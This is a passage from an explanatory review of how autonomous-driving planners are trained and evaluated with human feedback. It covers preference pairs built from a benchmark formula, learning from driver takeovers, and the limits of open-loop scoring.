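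The researchers used comparisons only in the evaluation. Five professional annotators saw pairs of trajectories from 199 clips, without knowing which model had produced them, and chose the one that fitted the intended style better. They judged TrajHF at least as good as the original policy in 75% of cases, and a policy that simply copied the aggressive drives at least as good in 65%. Both percentages include ties, so they don't show how often the annotators preferred either policy to the original. The researchers had also picked clips where the original policy was far from the intended style, which favours any retrained version.

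Li and colleagues used human judges because they had found that distance errors don't show whether a trajectory overtakes the cyclist. A trajectory that follows the cyclist at a similar speed can stay fairly close to the recorded one, while a trajectory that overtakes sooner than the driver did can end up further from it. But the training reward is also a distance of this kind, so it has the same limitation.

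Training with this reward still had an advantage over plain copying. On ordinary driving, TrajHF reduced the average distance error from 1.04 to 0.91, while copying raised it to 1.23. However, TrajHF's trajectories for a given scene also became less varied.

The paper's headline result, a score of 93.95 on the NAVSIM benchmark, tests the trajectory generator, which produced 100 candidates per scene and filtered them. A formula calculates the score, so the result provides little evidence about human feedback.

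### DriveDPO: preferences from a formula

NAVSIM's formula also supplies the preferences in *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark replays four seconds of a recorded scene with the planned trajectory in place of the real one, while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. It then calculates

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

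Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and published scores are the result multiplied by 100. A zero for collisions or for leaving the road makes the whole score zero.

The planner chooses among 8,192 standard trajectories distilled from human driving. It is first trained to favour trajectories that combine a high formula score with closeness to the recorded drive. A program then samples 1,024 trajectories in each scene and selects two as a preference pair. The preferred trajectory has the best combined score. The rejected one is the closest to the recorded drive among those with a formula score below 0.3, so it looks human but is unsafe. The planner is then trained on these pairs with the usual loss for direct preference optimisation.

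No person judged any of these pairs. The human input is the recorded drive, which contributed less to the score than the formula did. A planner trained only to copy the drive scored 82.5, one trained only on the formula scored 87.2, and one trained on both scored 88.8. Adding the pairs raised the score to 90.0. Pairing the best trajectory with the worst raised it only to 89.3, which suggests that a planner learns more from a near miss than from an obvious failure. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk.

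A formula can also give the recorded drivers the wrong score. They score 94.8, and *DriveZero* (2026) presents what it calls the first end-to-end planner to beat them. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that in 61.3% of scenes, some other trajectory scores higher than the driver's. The same paper counted 45,413 drives that scored below 95. Apart from any collision or road faults, all but 160 of them lost points only for progress, meaning that the driver didn't go far enough in four seconds. Some of these drivers may have been dawdling, but others may have slowed for something the formula doesn't measure.

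Comparisons by people are less common in this work. Yang and colleagues list one example, DriveCritic, which trains a vision-language model on pairs of trajectories that people have compared.

### What a takeover says about the seconds around it

Drivers also give feedback without being asked. When a driver takes the wheel, she shows that she preferred her own action to the machine's. The machine's driving just before the takeover is also suspect, because people need time to notice a problem and react. Her driving afterward is a short demonstration of how to recover, as with corrections on robot arms.

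Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, developed an early version of this idea, called Expert Intervention Learning. It also uses the times when the expert does nothing. If she leaves the machine alone, the program treats the machine's driving as good enough. If she takes over, the program marks the current state as bad and treats her actions as a nearly ideal way back to a good one. The program turns these labels into limits on the value it assigns to each state and action. In real and simulated driving, a car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

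The weakness is that corrections teach the machine mostly about the places where the driver stepped in. If she takes over early, as a careful driver should, the machine never sees the more dangerous states a moment later. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predicted states:

1. The program predicts where the car will go in the next second if it keeps doing the same thing, and draws the path on the screen.
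2. If the path looks bad, the person takes over with a gamepad for that second.
3. The program records that her action was better than the machine's, and copies this preference to the first few states on the predicted path.
4. The policy learns to imitate her actions and to satisfy the recorded preferences.

For the preferences, the program uses the loss from direct preference optimisation, applied to single actions and without a reference model.

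A person trained several methods in a driving simulator with heavy traffic. The three that used takeovers each had 10,000 time steps, or roughly 17 minutes of simulated driving:

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded human driving | 20,000 | 0% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Proxy value propagation, an earlier takeover method | 4,900 | 46% |
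| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |

The person succeeded 95% of the time. Expert Intervention Learning did badly here despite promising results in 2020, but driving these roads is harder than basic collision avoidance.

To test what the preferences added, Cai and colleagues ran further tests in which a trained program replaced the person. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for imitating the corrections without the preferences and 4% for using the preferences without imitation. The comparison implied by a takeover therefore seems to help a great deal, but only when combined with the demonstration that comes with it.

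Copying the preference forward involves a guess, since nobody knows what the person would have done in a state that never occurred. A swerve that is right now could be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the policy's shortfall in return grows no faster than

√(fitting error + label error) + coverage error

Copying the preference further ahead covers more of the states the car might reach, but makes more of the labels wrong. In the driving test, copying it four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

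### The second before

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, focus instead on the moments before a takeover. Their planner, TakeVLA, writes a short description of what it intends to do before it acts. In the second before a takeover, the human is not yet driving, so there is no better steering to copy, but the description can still be corrected. If the takeover prevented a crash, the frames before it get a label such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", and the planner learns to detect the danger sooner.

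In the first round of training, these labels raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The share of routes completed without a fault barely changed, from 68.0% to 68.4%. After three rounds of the full method, which also includes practice in reconstructed takeover scenes, the driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 and the time to collision increased by 11.76%.

In these tests, a rule-based program, not a human driver, took over when the planner failed to brake, was about to crash or got stuck. The program had access to the exact state of the simulated traffic. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same program as the expert in *TakeAD*, an earlier method that turns takeovers into preference pairs. They say academic researchers have hardly studied learning from takeovers because no takeover data are publicly available.

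Using a program in place of a person matters more here than in most simulations, because the researchers always know why the program took over. A person's reasons are often unclear, as they were with the robot arms. In a takeover that Li Auto classes as "too conservative", for example, the driver may have stepped in because the car was hesitating behind a parked van, and teaching it to stop sooner would be the wrong lesson. Someone has to establish the reason for a takeover before labelling the driving that led up to it.

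Not taking over is also ambiguous, because the driver may approve or may not be paying attention. Spencer and colleagues point out that experts often only want the machine to drive well enough that they don't have to intervene. Takeovers can therefore capture a driver's sense of danger, including parts she couldn't explain, but they can't show which of two acceptable drives she would prefer.

### From planned paths to moving cars

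Waymo's rater feedback score is open-loop. The planner proposes one trajectory for a recorded scene, and that trajectory is never carried out. The score therefore doesn't measure how small errors can build up on the road until the car leaves its lane. Errors build up in a similar way in robot arms trained only on demonstrations. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop scoring because realistic simulation of the cameras was too expensive, and they list this choice as a limitation.

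Seo and Joa show that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results. When they removed the written reasoning from their driving model, its planned trajectories came 3.3% closer to the recorded drives. But when the model controlled a car in a simulator, removing the reasoning lowered the number of scenes it passed from 252 to 243 out of 300 and raised at-fault collisions from 13 to 21. Each scene was run once, so the gap in passes could be partly chance. Their trained controller did better on both tests, so open-loop scores are still useful for finding promising planners, but they can't establish that a planner is safe.

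The choice of recordings also limits the conclusions. Waymo's scenes make up less than 0.03% of its driving, so they are a demanding test of unusual situations but omit the routine errors a car could make every day. The critical moments come after the recorded car has begun to react. A planner receives the car's last four seconds of motion and may get a hint from them that something is wrong, so the test is a weaker measure of whether it can notice problems early, as a skilled driver does.

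Yang and colleagues name limited testing on real vehicles as an open problem. TrajHF drew on real takeovers, but its evaluation used recorded clips. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports drives in a real car, comparing a planner trained only by imitation with a version also trained with reinforcement learning. On the main route, which included a curve, a safety driver stopped all 12 drives within 57 metres. The version with reinforcement learning got further in all six pairs of drives, by about ten metres on average, a result that chance alone would produce only 1.6% of the time. Both versions completed a straight route every time, but they steered towards the inner kerb on both of the curves tested.
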